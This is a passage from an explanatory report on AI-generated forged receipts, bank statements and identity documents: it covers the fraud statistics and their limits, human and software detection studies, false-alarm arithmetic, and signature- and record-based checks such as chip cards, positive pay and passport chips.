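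Most of the speed therefore came from ordinary automation. Customers could upload a spreadsheet and get hundreds of documents back. Resistant AI considers this one of the service's two real innovations, along with generated portraits and signatures. The portraits and signatures mattered most to bulk buyers, because someone opening a thousand accounts under false names needs a thousand different faces.

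A seller of plain templates may have earned more than OnlyFake did. In *Man Charged with Operating Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Montana Driver’s Licenses* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Montana accuses Zahid Hasan, of Bangladesh, of selling a US passport template for $12 and a Montana license template for $14.05. He allegedly took in more than $2.9 million from about 1,400 customers between 2021 and 2025. That averages about $2,000 per customer, enough for roughly 150 templates at those prices, so if the indictment is right, much of the money came from people who forged regularly or resold what they bought.

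A picture of a fake passport cost about $12 for a buyer who could edit a template and $15 for one who could not. OnlyFake hardly changed the price, but it removed the need for skill. Entrust, which sells identity checks, acknowledges in *Identity in the Age of Deepfakes* (2025) that forgers had been editing online templates in Photoshop for years. Lemonnier's *Global Document Fraud Report 2026* (2026), written for Resistant AI, counts more than 160 websites selling templates that imitate documents from about 15,000 banks, utilities and other issuers, at an average price of $28.29.

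Newer image models can draw a whole document without a template. For most of 2025 they did this well only for receipts and tended to garble the text of anything more complicated. Lemonnier dates the change to November 2025, when Google released Nano Banana Pro, a model that can produce a bank statement with readable text and totals that add up. Experian's Richard Atkinson picked the same month. Resistant AI profits from alarm about AI, but Lemonnier dismisses the AI document fraud reported before that month as "noise", which suggests the account is not alarmist.

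Generative AI was worse at forging identity documents than other documents. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* concluded that people were overestimating the risk, especially where checks examine a document's material and texture.

### Receipts, pay stubs and bank statements

The most-quoted figures on AI-made receipts come from AppZen, whose software checks employees' expense claims. In June 2026, *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026) reported that AI had replaced templates from disreputable websites as the leading way to fake an expense receipt. Resistant AI and Inscribe, which reviews documents for US financial institutions, have published figures on the documents that lenders rely on. Inscribe's figures appear in *What does AI-generated document fraud look like in 2026?* (Lara, 2026).

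| Company | Documents it checks | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| AppZen | Expense receipts | AI made none of the fakes it flagged in March 2025 and 70.8% of them by mid-May 2026 |
| Resistant AI | Bank statements, tax forms, utility bills and others, but not identity documents | AI made about 5% of the documents rejected as fraud in one sample |
| Inscribe | Bank statements, pay stubs, invoices, tax forms | The monthly number flagged as AI-made rose fourfold from June 2025 to May 2026 |

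AI overtook templates first in forged receipts. This happened at AppZen in April 2026, while at Inscribe template fraud was still two to three times higher than AI fraud in the middle of the year. The difference makes sense because a forger can invent a restaurant, but a bank statement has to look like a real bank's. Bank statements made up about a quarter of the documents that Inscribe flagged as AI-made, followed by invoices and payslips.

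Inscribe's figure covers only documents that AI generated from scratch. Lara worries more about genuine documents with one or two details altered by AI, such as a higher balance or salary, because nearly everything in them is real.

PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) reports that AppZen counted 1,471 receipts made with AI, from 745 employees at 174 companies, claiming $148,143 in total. That is about two receipts per employee and $850 per company. The receipts averaged about $100, compared with $182 for fakes made from templates. PYMNTS suggests that employees keep the amounts low to stay under the limit for automatic approval. Cost may matter too, since paying $28 for a template makes little sense for a $40 lunch, but an employee with a free image generator can fake small receipts at no expense.

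A few employees faked much more than most. Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* describes one who submitted 45 fake receipts averaging just under $50, and another whose fakes totaled $12,900. At one very large company, 41 percent of the offenders had submitted fakes more than once.

### What these numbers can show

The 70.8 percent is the AI-generated share of the fake receipts that AppZen's software caught. If an employer's staff submit 100 template fakes a month and then switch to ChatGPT for 70 of them, the AI share rises from zero to 70 percent, but the employer loses no more than before. To show that forgery had increased, AppZen would need to publish fakes as a share of all the receipts it checked over the same fourteen months. Its technology chief, Kunal Verma, describes that share only as "extremely small".

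The count of 1,471 receipts and the 70.8 percent share also seem to cover different periods. *AI-Generated Receipts Reshape Expense Fraud Controls* (Corbeels, 2026) describes data from March 2025 to mid-May 2026. AI fakes first outnumbered template fakes in April 2026, so the percentage looks like the share in the last few weeks, while the count probably built up over the whole period. Dividing one by the other is therefore not a reliable way to estimate the total number of fakes.

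News coverage has overstated AppZen's figures. The company reported that AI fakes made up about 14 percent of the fraudulent documents submitted in September 2025, according to *Expenses fraud* (2025) from ICAEW, the English accountancy body. Fox Business' *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts* turned this into 14 percent of all fraudulent documents that employers received. PYMNTS's headline presents a later AppZen figure, 71 percent, as a share of "expense fraud", much of which involves no forgery. The same article covers a survey in which more than a quarter of US employees admitted passing off personal purchases as business expenses, which they could have done with real receipts.

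That survey, commissioned by the expense software company Emburse, also found that 40 percent of US workers and 29 percent of British ones had used AI to make a fake receipt. Among US workers, 19 percent had invented a purchase, 15 percent had inflated a real one, and 6 percent had only recreated a receipt they lost. Even the 34 percent who invented or inflated a purchase are hard to reconcile with AppZen's data. If AppZen's 174 companies averaged just 1,000 employees each, its 745 offenders would be 0.4 percent of the staff. The software certainly misses some fakes, but for both numbers to be right, it would have to miss nearly all the offenders. The survey is probably further off.

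Growth figures have a different weakness, because the number of fakes a company flags depends on three things:

fakes flagged = documents checked × share that are fake × share of fakes detected

If a firm checks twice as many documents and its software improves from catching 40 percent of AI fakes to catching 80 percent, it will flag four times as many fakes even if forgers are no busier. Inscribe launched its AI detector in the middle of 2025, so its fourfold rise in flagged fakes is measured from the detector's first weeks. Lara gives no monthly totals of documents checked. The rise was steady, so a single gang is unlikely to have caused it, but new customers and a better detector could have.

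Lemonnier acknowledges that Resistant AI's detection improved during 2025 and warns against attributing the annual change to growth in fraud alone. Caution is also warranted because the report gives the change as 90 percent in one place, which would mean that AI fakes nearly doubled, and as "90X" in another, which would mean that they multiplied by ninety.

The most believable figures are those that do not help the companies sell anything. A firm that sells AI detection would rather not report that AI accounts for 5 percent of the fraud it rejects, or that old-fashioned templates are still two or three times as common. It is fairly safe to conclude from these figures that forgers are switching to AI and that they switched fastest for receipts. The figures do not show whether the number of forgers has grown.

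When a company flags a forged document before payment, the employer or lender loses no money, as with a counterfeit banknote seized before anyone accepts it. No one publishes how much employers and lenders have paid out on documents they later found to be false, which would be the equivalent of figures for counterfeit notes passed to the public.

### What banks and regulators have found

In February 2026 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest home lender, reported itself to police over as much as A$1 billion in suspect mortgages. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank reports itself to police over possible $1 billion mortgage fraud* reports that some of the documents are believed to have been made with AI. According to Information Age's *AI heist*, neither the bank nor the authorities had publicly explained how AI was used. Commonwealth Bank intensified its review after National Australia Bank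 discovered an alleged A$150 million fraud. Commonwealth Bank's investigators were also looking for shell companies and suspicious deposits.

In August AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, published the results of Operation Claw, which pooled data from ten banks. The warning signs were false or misleading documents and the same mortgage brokers, accountants and law firms recurring across applications. MPA's *AUSTRAC refers hundreds over alleged mortgage fraud* reports that the agency's chief executive also described shell companies, fake invoices and falsified payslips. None of this requires AI, since a crooked broker who has sent lenders false payslips for years already knows what they should look like.

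Estimates of the lending involved range from hundreds of millions of dollars, in Tchetchenian's report, to the A$4 billion that AML Intelligence (2026) attributes to press coverage. These sums are the value of the loans, not the banks' losses. A bank loses money only if the borrower stops paying and the house sells for less than the debt. Operation Claw found some borrowers making repayments with money from abroad or from third parties. In those cases, the harm may be money laundering rather than a loss to the bank.

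Britain's figures are better established, but they cover fraud of every kind. The banking trade body UK Finance reported fraud losses of £629.3 million in the first half of 2025 and a 17 percent rise in cases, according to an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells on fabricated receipts and other scams. These figures don't measure how much of the rise, if any, came from forged documents.

### Compared with the inkjet years

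In 1993 the National Research Council imagined an office worker copying money on his employer's machine. Some workers now use their employers' AI tools to forge receipts. Of the workers in the Emburse survey who admitted making a fake receipt with AI, 40 percent had used tools their employer paid for. The amounts are small, as they were for the first people caught printing money on inkjets, who made roughly $320 per case in 1992 and 1993. Offenders in AppZen's data claimed an average of $200 each, in dollars worth less than half as much as in the early 1990s.

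AI forgery has spread much faster than digital counterfeiting did. Digital counterfeits took about ten years to grow from a tenth of the fake money detected in the United States to just over half, while AI-generated receipts went from none of the fake receipts AppZen detected to most of them in 14 months. Employees did not have to buy anything, and many already had the tool open on their screens. In *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026), a forensic accountant says that the difficulty of using Photoshop used to keep people from doctoring receipts, but that nothing stops them now.

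Home printers mostly replaced offset presses without increasing the total amount of counterfeit money. AI may likewise be replacing templates without adding much forgery, but the receipt figures are equally consistent with a large increase. An employee who uploads a fake receipt doesn't have to get it past a cashier, as someone spending a counterfeit note does. But the employer knows who submitted every receipt and keeps them all on file, so one exposed fake can lead an auditor back through years of that employee's claims. A shop that finds a bad $20 note in the till usually doesn't know who paid with it.

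The difference from the inkjet years is greater for professional forgers, because those who send files to lenders or online marketplaces do not need a network that could lead the police to them. Resistant AI traced 23,352 documents submitted to a single customer to one coordinated operation. In 2024, before image models could draw a decent bank statement, it had found an operation three times that size.

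## Can people and software spot AI-made documents?

A loan reviewer often reads an applicant's bank statements and pay stubs before anyone contacts the bank or the employer. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether three people who had done this work would notice forgeries.

### Three loan reviewers

The researchers took 47 genuine PDFs, including statements, pay stubs and tax forms, that 12 banks, employers and other companies had issued to the first author. AI agents replaced the author's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three invented applicants and left every amount, date and balance unchanged. Much the same group had already found in *Agents That Edit Documents* (2026) that coding agents can make requested changes to real financial PDFs.

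The researchers produced 134 forged files. Three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors each reviewed one applicant's documents. The researchers asked them to follow their ordinary procedure and report any doubts about authenticity, but did not tell them the documents were forged.

The reviewers returned 132 judgments and cleared 115 of the files. Only 14 judgments (10.6 percent) raised a concern that the researchers could trace to the forgery. All 14 came from mismatched numbers, such as an account number that ended in different digits in two parts of one statement. The agents had introduced these errors, and the researchers had knowingly left them in. Reviewers caught 9 of the 23 files whose numbers did not match within the document, but only 5 of the 78 whose only mismatch was with another document. They raised no valid concern about the other 31.

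Nobody caught a forgery by its appearance. Reviewers thought seven savings statements looked cropped, edited or inconsistent, but the genuine statements have the same layout and shading. They also questioned a large transfer and a brokerage account with a zero balance, but both were real.

Three reviewers are too few to show how often the profession misses forgeries. One of them changed 18 labels from suspicious to clear after reporting a mistake, so one person could change the results a lot. The packages contained no genuine files, so the study can't show how many honest applicants the reviewers would have doubted. The reviewers earned $25 or $30 each, well under a dollar a document, and a lender would probably check a real loan more carefully. The study comes from Scam AI, a company that builds software to detect forged documents and so benefits if people do badly. But the forgeries were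 not especially careful, since they still contained the only clue that the reviewers found.

### People who judge a document's looks

People do better when asked how real a document looks. In *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), 30 people each rated the realism of about 100 receipts from 1 to 5, drawn from a mixture of 935 AI-made receipts and 300 real ones. They spent a median of 14 seconds on each. If a rating of 3 or less counts as calling a receipt fake, they caught 77 percent of the AI-made receipts and wrongly rejected 12 percent of the real ones. That is a sensitivity (d′) of 1.9, about the same as for people who handled a banknote for a second. Counting a rating of 4 as fake too raises those percentages to 93 and 31.

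Those receipts came from an OpenAI image model released in 2025, and images from newer generators are harder to spot. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested ordinary people on ten categories of image that might serve as legal evidence. They caught 93 percent of the images from the weakest generator, but only about half of those from three of the strongest. They also rejected more than 27 percent of real images in every category, and they rejected real receipts and lists most often.

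AI edits to a genuine document may be even harder to spot. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports on *When the Forger Is the Judge* (2026), for which researchers had OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 alter totals, dates and transaction numbers on more than 3,000 receipts and forms. Participants correctly identified the fakes 50.1 percent of the time, about the same as chance. The AI models tested could not reliably spot them either. These researchers, too, have ties to Scam AI.

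Some accountants are more confident. One person told ICAEW in 2025, "I've yet to see an AI‑generated receipt that would genuinely fool me." That is weak evidence, because people don't notice the receipts that fool them.

### What detection software looks for

Software can use clues that people cannot see or don't have time to check:

- Image generators leave faint, regular patterns in their pictures, some of them from the step that enlarges a small internal version of the image. A detector learns to recognize these from examples.
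- Editing part of a picture can disturb it locally. A camera adds its own noise to a photo, and JPEG compression works on small blocks of it, so a pasted number may not match its surroundings. Cruder edits leave the wrong font, uneven spacing or a break in the background, according to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity document fraud.
- A PDF contains more than the page it displays, such as fonts, dates and details of the software that made it. An edit can leave evidence there.
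- The contents may contradict each other, as when a total does not match the items above it.

### Receipts that don't add up

Zhang and colleagues also gave their receipts to five AI models that can read images, none of which had special training for the task. The table includes the human participants for comparison. Sensitivity was calculated for this report from the other two columns.

| Who judged the receipts | AI-made receipts caught | Real receipts flagged | Sensitivity (d′) |
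|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 2.9 |
| People | 77.0% | 12.0% | 1.9 |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 0.9 |

Grok 4 caught nearly every fake because it called nearly every receipt fake. Claude did best, largely by checking the arithmetic, and it reported a wrong sum on 97 percent of the AI-made receipts. The image model drew digits as shapes without calculating anything, so the items might add up to $24.74 when the printed subtotal was $24.99. People who glance at a receipt for 14 seconds miss such errors because they don't add up the items.

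The researchers estimated how well the models would detect fake receipts if forgers corrected the arithmetic. Claude's F1 score, a kind of average of the share of fakes caught and the share of flagged receipts that are fake, would fall from 0.975 to 0.918, and Gemini's from 0.890 to 0.840. The drops are small because the receipts had other faults, including addresses in "Anytown, USA".

These scores probably overstate how well detectors work today, since newer image models can get the totals right. Also, the real receipts in the test were JPEG files and the AI-made ones were PNG files, so differences in compression may have given the detectors an unintended clue.

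### One changed number

Changing one figure on a real receipt leaves the rest of it genuine. For *AIForge-Doc* (2026), Wu, Zhou and colleagues made 4,061 forgeries this way, using two commercial AI image editors on receipts and forms in nine languages. The altered area was typically less than 1 percent of the image.

The researchers tested three detectors on 812 of the forgeries and the 812 originals. TruFor looks for inconsistent noise in photographs, and DocTamper was trained on documents altered with ordinary editing software. The third, GPT-4o, is a general AI model that the researchers asked whether a number had changed. The table gives each detector's AUC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen forgery a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine document. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

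| Detector | AUC on an earlier test | AUC on AI-edited documents |
|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| DocTamper | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | not available | 0.51 |

AI editing does not explain the whole drop. TruFor's earlier test used ordinary photographs, so the new test changed both the type of image and the method of editing. DocTamper was earlier tested on the same kind of forgeries it was trained on. The researchers also checked every forgery and kept only those with legible, realistic text, which makes the test harder than one based on an average forger's work.

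GPT-4o's failure is less surprising given that about a third of the forgeries changed a telephone number or an address, and nothing else on a receipt contradicts a wrong telephone number. Checking for contradictions works much better on a receipt that an AI model invented entirely.

TruFor's score also depended on which AI editor made the forgery. It was 0.78 for one and 0.52 for the other, although the lower figure is based on only 85 forgeries.

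Detectors also have trouble with ordinary editing. In *DocForge-Bench*, Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran 14 published detectors on eight collections of altered documents, without adjusting the detectors first. Each detector scores every pixel from 0 to 1 and marks those above 0.5 as altered. Altered pixels tended to score higher than unaltered ones, with AUCs of 0.76 or more, but so few scored above 0.5 that the detectors correctly marked almost none of them.

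The cause is the size of the edits, which cover 0.3 to 4 percent of these documents, compared with 10 to 30 percent of the photographs on which researchers usually test such detectors. In the cases tested, choosing a new cutoff from ten sample documents closed 39 to 55 percent of the gap between the actual scores and the best possible ones. A lender that buys a detector could do this if it had ten forgeries of the right kind and knew where the edits were. Zhao and colleagues still concluded that none of the 14 detectors works reliably on varied documents without adjustment. They also say that their collections predate editing with generative AI, which would presumably make the results worse.

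Scam AI has ties to this benchmark as well as to *AIForge-Doc* and *GPT4o-Receipt*. It releases its data so that others can check the results, but independent evidence would help.

### Unfamiliar generators

Fu and colleagues, at Baidu and three Chinese universities, reached similar conclusions. They compared the AI-made documents in their pilot with AI versions of 545 ordinary photographs, made with the same image models. They set each detector's cutoff so that it accepted 95 percent of the real pictures. The best detector caught 73 percent of the AI photographs but only 59 percent of the AI documents.

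Documents are harder for detectors because much of a page is blank. Most detectors found more evidence around dense text than on empty paper, but many examine only the center of an image. The researchers built their own detector, and pointing it at the densest text raised its accuracy on their full collection from 69.5 to 79.1 percent. Training it on documents instead of ordinary photographs raised accuracy further, to 85.3 percent.

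Half the pictures in the full collection were genuine, so guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. Nine existing detectors had average accuracies between 50.6 and 70.2 percent. The researchers' own detector did better on average, but its accuracy ranged from more than 99 percent on pictures from some generators to about 60 percent on those from one recent commercial model. It was trained on images that an older model had reconstructed, so its training included no pictures from the generators in the test.

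The worst results came from documents that had never been on paper, which include most modern bank statements and pay stubs. The researchers' detector scored 66 percent on files edited with one AI model and 50 percent on those edited with another. One of the existing detectors scored 8.3 percent. With equal numbers of genuine and edited files, a score that low means it flagged at least 83 percent of the genuine files and accepted at least 83 percent of the edited ones.

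### Compressed and re-photographed images

Websites often compress uploaded pictures, which can erase the faint patterns that detectors rely on. Fu and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which many detectors fell to nearly 50 percent accuracy after light JPEG compression. For their pilot, they chose newer detectors that had held up better and saved all the AI-made pictures with the same light compression. Their results therefore apply to sturdier detectors and lightly compressed pictures.

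Photographing a document on a screen, or a printout of it, adds the camera's own noise to whatever traces the file had. Neither *DocForge-Bench* nor the collection by Fu and colleagues tests this. Software can instead look for signs of the screen or the print. *Receipt Replay OOD* (2026) provides 497 photographs of real receipts and 804 of receipts shown on a screen, for testing such software under unfamiliar conditions. This check is useful whether or not AI made the document, since a remote check usually requires a photo of the original. But it also flags honest people who photograph a statement on their laptop because they don't know how to download it.

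### Clues inside the file

A lender who asks for the original PDF can examine the file as well as the page. *Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection* (Millet, Valade and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs eight checks on a PDF and combines them into a risk score. The program examines the file's format, structure, fonts, images and metadata (stored details of how and when the file was made). It also looks for malware and for material laid over the original page, and compares the text from two sources, which can expose a page whose displayed text differs from its stored text.

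This might have worked on some of the forged loan documents. The AI agents had left the original holder's name in the bookmarks of the pay stubs, and none of the three reviewers mentioned it. A simple program that reads bookmarks could find the second name there.

File checks fail when the lender accepts a photo or a scan, because neither keeps the original file's structure. They can also flag honest applicants as forgers, because merging three statements into one file or deleting a page of advertisements changes the file's structure but none of the figures.

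### Why most alarms are false

When forgeries are rare, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 documents, of which 100 are forged, and its detector catches 90 percent of forgeries but wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine documents. It would flag 90 forgeries and 495 genuine documents, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15 percent, would be correct.

In general,

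share of alarms that are right = f × h ÷ (f × h + (1 − f) × a)

where f is the share of documents that are forged, h is the hit rate and a is the false-alarm rate. The table applies this to the example and to some of the test results, assuming that those detectors would do as well in practice.

| Detector | Forged, out of 10,000 | Alarms | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example (90% caught, 5% wrongly flagged) | 100 | 585 | 90 | 15% |
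| Same detector, forgeries rarer | 10 | 509 | 9 | 2% |
| Same detector, forgeries commoner | 600 | 1,010 | 540 | 53% |
| Best detector in the pilot by Fu and colleagues | 100 | 554 | 59 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, on receipts | 100 | 308 | 81 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, on receipts | 100 | 790 | 97 | 12% |
| People, on receipts | 100 | 1,265 | 77 | 6% |

Gemini is correct about twice as often as Claude when it flags a document as fake, although it misses far more fakes. When forgeries are rare, the share of flags that are correct depends more on a low false-alarm rate than on a high hit rate.

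The true share of forgeries is hard to know. Valleskey (2026), in *Why bank statement fraud is the #1 document concern for lenders*, reports that Inscribe flagged about one in sixteen of the documents it processed in 2025, but some of those flags may be wrong. The detector in the example would flag the same share even if only 1.5 percent of documents were forged. Inscribe's software may make fewer mistakes, but Valleskey gives no false-alarm rate. The share of forgeries is probably much lower for expense receipts, since AppZen calls it extremely small.

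A detector can be very useful even if only 15 percent of the documents it flags are forged. By checking the 585 flagged documents out of 10,000, a lender will find 90 of the 100 forgeries. If the lender instead rejects every flagged applicant, it will turn away 495 honest people along with the 90 forgers. Asking the bank about each flagged statement would avoid that.

A second detector also helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it were equally accurate, it would flag 81 of the 90 forgeries and about 25 of the 495 genuine documents, so 77 percent of the documents flagged by both would be forgeries. But the lender would miss 19 forgeries instead of 10. Two programs trained on the same images tend to make the same mistakes, so combining an image detector with a check on the file or the arithmetic makes more sense.

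### Can detectors keep up?

Each identified forgery can help train the next detector. Training on documents raised the accuracy of Fu and colleagues' detector by six points. *Detect Any AI Counterfeited Text Image* (Qu, 2026) describes a training collection with hundreds of times more real and counterfeit text images than earlier ones, from many more generators, which should help detectors cope with new generators. *Perception, Verdict, and Evolution* (Wu, 2026) proposes a detector that keeps refining itself, although the tests used general images, not documents. Companies that check documents for many lenders also see a lot of forgeries, and when a gang sends thousands, they have many to compare.

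However, the best forgeries are the least likely to be labelled as forgeries in training data. A borrower who keeps up the payments may never give the lender a reason to doubt his forged bank statement. If the lender uses its accepted documents as examples of genuine ones, the detector will learn to accept similar forgeries.

Generators are also improving quickly. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports clear progress in how current models draw text, so looking for the obvious flaws of early generators is no longer enough.

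A forger with access to a detector can also test each version of a document and discard any that fail, which costs almost nothing when an AI model makes the versions. Central banks protected their banknote detector by keeping its workings secret. That is harder for a company that sells its software widely, and academic researchers usually publish their detectors. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that forgers could use their collection to make documents that are harder to detect.

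Lenders can slow this down by limiting applications and not explaining why they rejected a document, but then honest applicants can't tell what went wrong. The forger also can't be sure that the lender uses the detector he tested against, or that it doesn't use others as well.

Testing forgeries against detectors is worth the trouble for a professional who sends out thousands of documents. An employee who fakes a lunch receipt probably won't bother, so detectors should keep working longer against casual forgers, but they may catch fewer of the people who cause the largest losses.

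A forger who tests one image at a time will find it harder to beat a check that compares documents with each other, because every name, number and payment in an application has to agree. People are bad at spotting mismatches. None of the three loan reviewers reported that account numbers on the bank statements disagreed with those on the payslips. Software could compare these details for every applicant, but Ren and colleagues warn that honest people also have several accounts and change addresses. They did not measure how many false alarms this would cause. A forger who keeps all the details consistent would still pass this check.

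## Checking a signature or a record instead of the document's look

Even a forger whose documents are consistent in every detail lacks the issuer's secret key and cannot change a bank's records. Payment cards provide the longest-running evidence of how fraud changes when verifiers check a code instead of a document's look.

### Payment cards

A card's magnetic stripe contains the account number, the expiry date and a short security code that the bank computed when it issued the card. None of this changes during the life of the card, so a thief who hides a small reader in a gas pump can copy everything the bank will check onto a blank card.

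A chip also contains a secret key, which it never gives out. When a customer pays with one:

1. The shop's terminal sends the chip the amount, the date and a random number.
2. The chip combines these with a counter that goes up by one at each purchase, and uses its key to compute a code from them.
3. The terminal sends the code to the bank.
4. The bank, which has the same key, computes the code itself and approves the purchase only if the two match.

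A thief who records the code cannot reuse it, because the next terminal will send a different random number. Checking the code takes the same secret key as making it, so only the bank can check it, and for that reason it is not quite a digital signature.

Criminals have got around chips without copying them. In 2010, Murdoch and colleagues at Cambridge showed that a device placed between a stolen card and the terminal could report a correct PIN whatever the thief typed. A French gang used the idea in 2011, attaching a second chip to about 40 stolen cards, and spent just under €600,000. Each card needed a genuine stolen chip, so the gang could not make many copies from one card.

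Britain adopted chip cards early, and customers had to use them with a PIN from February 2006. The table gives the British banking industry's loss figures.

| Year | Counterfeit cards | Purchases without the card |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £129.7 million | £150.8 million |
| 2008 | £169.8 million | £328.4 million |
| 2011 | £36.1 million | £220.9 million |
| 2019 | £12.8 million | £470.2 million |

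Counterfeiting rose at first because British cards still had a stripe, which thieves copied in Britain and used in the many countries that still accepted it. Losses in face-to-face purchases at British shops fell from £219 million in 2004 to £99 million in 2008, while losses on British cards used abroad rose from £93 million to £230 million. Once more countries had chip terminals and banks got better at detecting unusual purchases abroad, counterfeit losses fell by more than 90 percent from their peak.

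Fraud on purchases made without the card more than doubled between 2004 and 2008. Online shoppers enter the card number, the expiry date and the three digits on the back without using the chip. Like the data on the stripe, these details stay the same from one purchase to the next. The growth in this fraud after 2008 is a poor measure of how much fraud the chip displaced. Online sales rose from about 5 percent of British retail in 2008 to about 19 percent in 2019, while losses on purchases made without the card rose by 43 percent, so the loss on each pound spent online fell.

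The United States switched to chip cards a decade later, so King (2019), writing for the Atlanta Fed, could use Britain, France and Australia as a guide to what American banks should expect. From October 2015, the card networks charged counterfeit fraud losses to whichever side, the bank or the shop, had not adopted chips. The Federal Reserve (2018) found that the share of in-person spending that used a chip rose from 3.2 percent in 2015 to 26.4 percent in 2016. Counterfeit losses fell from $3 billion to $2.6 billion.

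Counterfeits were the largest type of US card fraud in 2015, with 44 percent of losses against 39 percent for the misuse of card numbers, according to Digital Transactions' *Counterfeiting’s Reign As the King of U.S. Payment Fraud*. The order reversed a year later. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) reports that all in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion.

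So in-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion and remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion. How much of that was displacement depends on how fast remote fraud would have grown without chips:

displaced share = (actual rise in remote fraud − rise expected anyway) ÷ fall in in-person fraud

If remote fraud would have grown by 10 percent anyway, the share is 108 percent, and chips saved nothing overall that year. If it would have grown by 25 percent, the share is 42 percent. The displacement was large in both cases. No kind of forgery offers a better measurement of displacement, but this one covers only the first year. The Kansas City Fed (2025) notes that the Federal Reserve has not estimated remote fraud rates across all card types for any year since 2016.

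Some American evidence suggests chips achieved less than the 2016 figures imply. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*, looked at debit cards on "dual-message" networks, which approve a purchase and settle it in separate messages, usually without a PIN. The counterfeit fraud rate on those networks has not declined, and the rate for lost and stolen cards has gone up. Losses have fallen for banks but risen for shops and cardholders.

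Visa, however, reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had adopted chips was 87 percent lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. Both findings can be true if thieves took their copied stripes to shops without chip readers. Gas stations were an obvious place to go, since the networks didn't make them pay for counterfeit fraud at the pump until April 2021. Copying a stripe will start to become pointless only when Mastercard stops issuing cards with stripes, which it plans to do in 2029.

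Online shops have since begun asking for their own version of the chip's code, such as a passcode sent to the customer's phone. That briefly deterred thieves in Britain, according to the consumer group Which?, but cases rose by 13 percent in 2025 to a record 3.2 million. Computer Weekly reports that losses rose by only 3 percent, to £423.5 million. The average loss per case fell from £145 to about £132, so thieves seem to be taking smaller amounts more often. Card checks cannot stop fraud in which a criminal persuades the victim to send the money, and losses to that kind of fraud rose by 19 percent.

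### Cheques

A paper cheque has security features such as a watermark and paper that stains if someone tries to wash off the ink. Since October 2004 American banks have been able to send each other pictures of cheques instead of the paper, and Britain finished a similar change in 2019. The picture does not show whether the paper has a watermark or feels right. If the customer photographs the cheque with a phone, nobody at any bank handles it, and the customer can try to deposit the same cheque somewhere else.

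Images also made clearing faster. A British cheque now clears in one working day instead of six, so a forger has less time before a bad cheque is discovered.

The best defense is to check a document against a record instead of examining its paper or picture. Under a service called positive pay, a company sends its bank a list of every cheque it writes, with the number and the amount. When a cheque comes in, the bank's computer looks it up. If a thief steals a cheque for $1,200 and changes it to $9,200, the amounts differ and the bank asks the company whether to pay. The check also catches a counterfeit with an invented number, because that number isn't on the list. Basic positive pay misses a cheque on which a thief has changed only the payee's name, so some banks now compare the name too.

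Positive pay, which checks cheques against a list of numbers and amounts, would catch much of the cheque fraud that American banks see. The US Treasury's FinCEN studied 15,417 bank reports about cheques stolen from the mail, filed over six months in 2023 and involving $688 million. Thieves altered the cheque in 44 percent of cases and used it as a template for counterfeits in 26 percent. In another 20 percent they just signed the stolen cheque and deposited it, which positive pay cannot detect.

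Cheque fraud in the United States has been growing. Banks filed more than 680,000 reports of it in 2022, nearly double the number in 2021, and 63 percent of the organizations that the Association for Financial Professionals surveyed had faced it in 2024. Reports don't measure losses, though, and FinCEN had asked banks to look out for stolen mail. Thieves who steal cheques from mailboxes and sell them online probably explain the surge better than imaging does, because American banks had been exchanging cheque images for well over a decade when it began.

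British cheque fraud losses fell from £53.6 million in 2019, the year the switch to images finished, to £12.3 million in 2020. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) has one page on cheques and nine on cards. Few people in Britain still write cheques, which protects a payment system better than any security feature. The US government has also moved away from cheques, and stopped mailing most of its own at the end of September 2025.

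Positive pay costs money and takes effort, so most of its users are businesses. India has extended the idea to the public. Since January 2021, its banks have let customers confirm the details of any cheque for 50,000 rupees or more, and banks may require this for cheques of 500,000 rupees or more.

### How a border officer checks a passport chip

A passport chip holds the details printed on the photo page and a digital copy of the photo. It also holds a list of hashes, which are short numbers computed from each group of data. Changing one letter of a name changes its hash completely. The issuing state signs the list. A border reader checks the chip as follows:

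1. It scans the printed lines at the bottom of the photo page and uses the passport number, birth date and expiry date to unlock the chip, so that nobody can read a closed passport in a pocket.
2. It copies the data, the list of hashes and the signature.
3. It computes each hash again and compares it with the list. A mismatch means that somebody changed the data.
4. It checks the signature on the list with the public key of the office that signed it. The certificate for that key is usually on the chip.
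5. It checks that certificate against the issuing state's own master certificate, which the reader must already have, and against a list of canceled ones.

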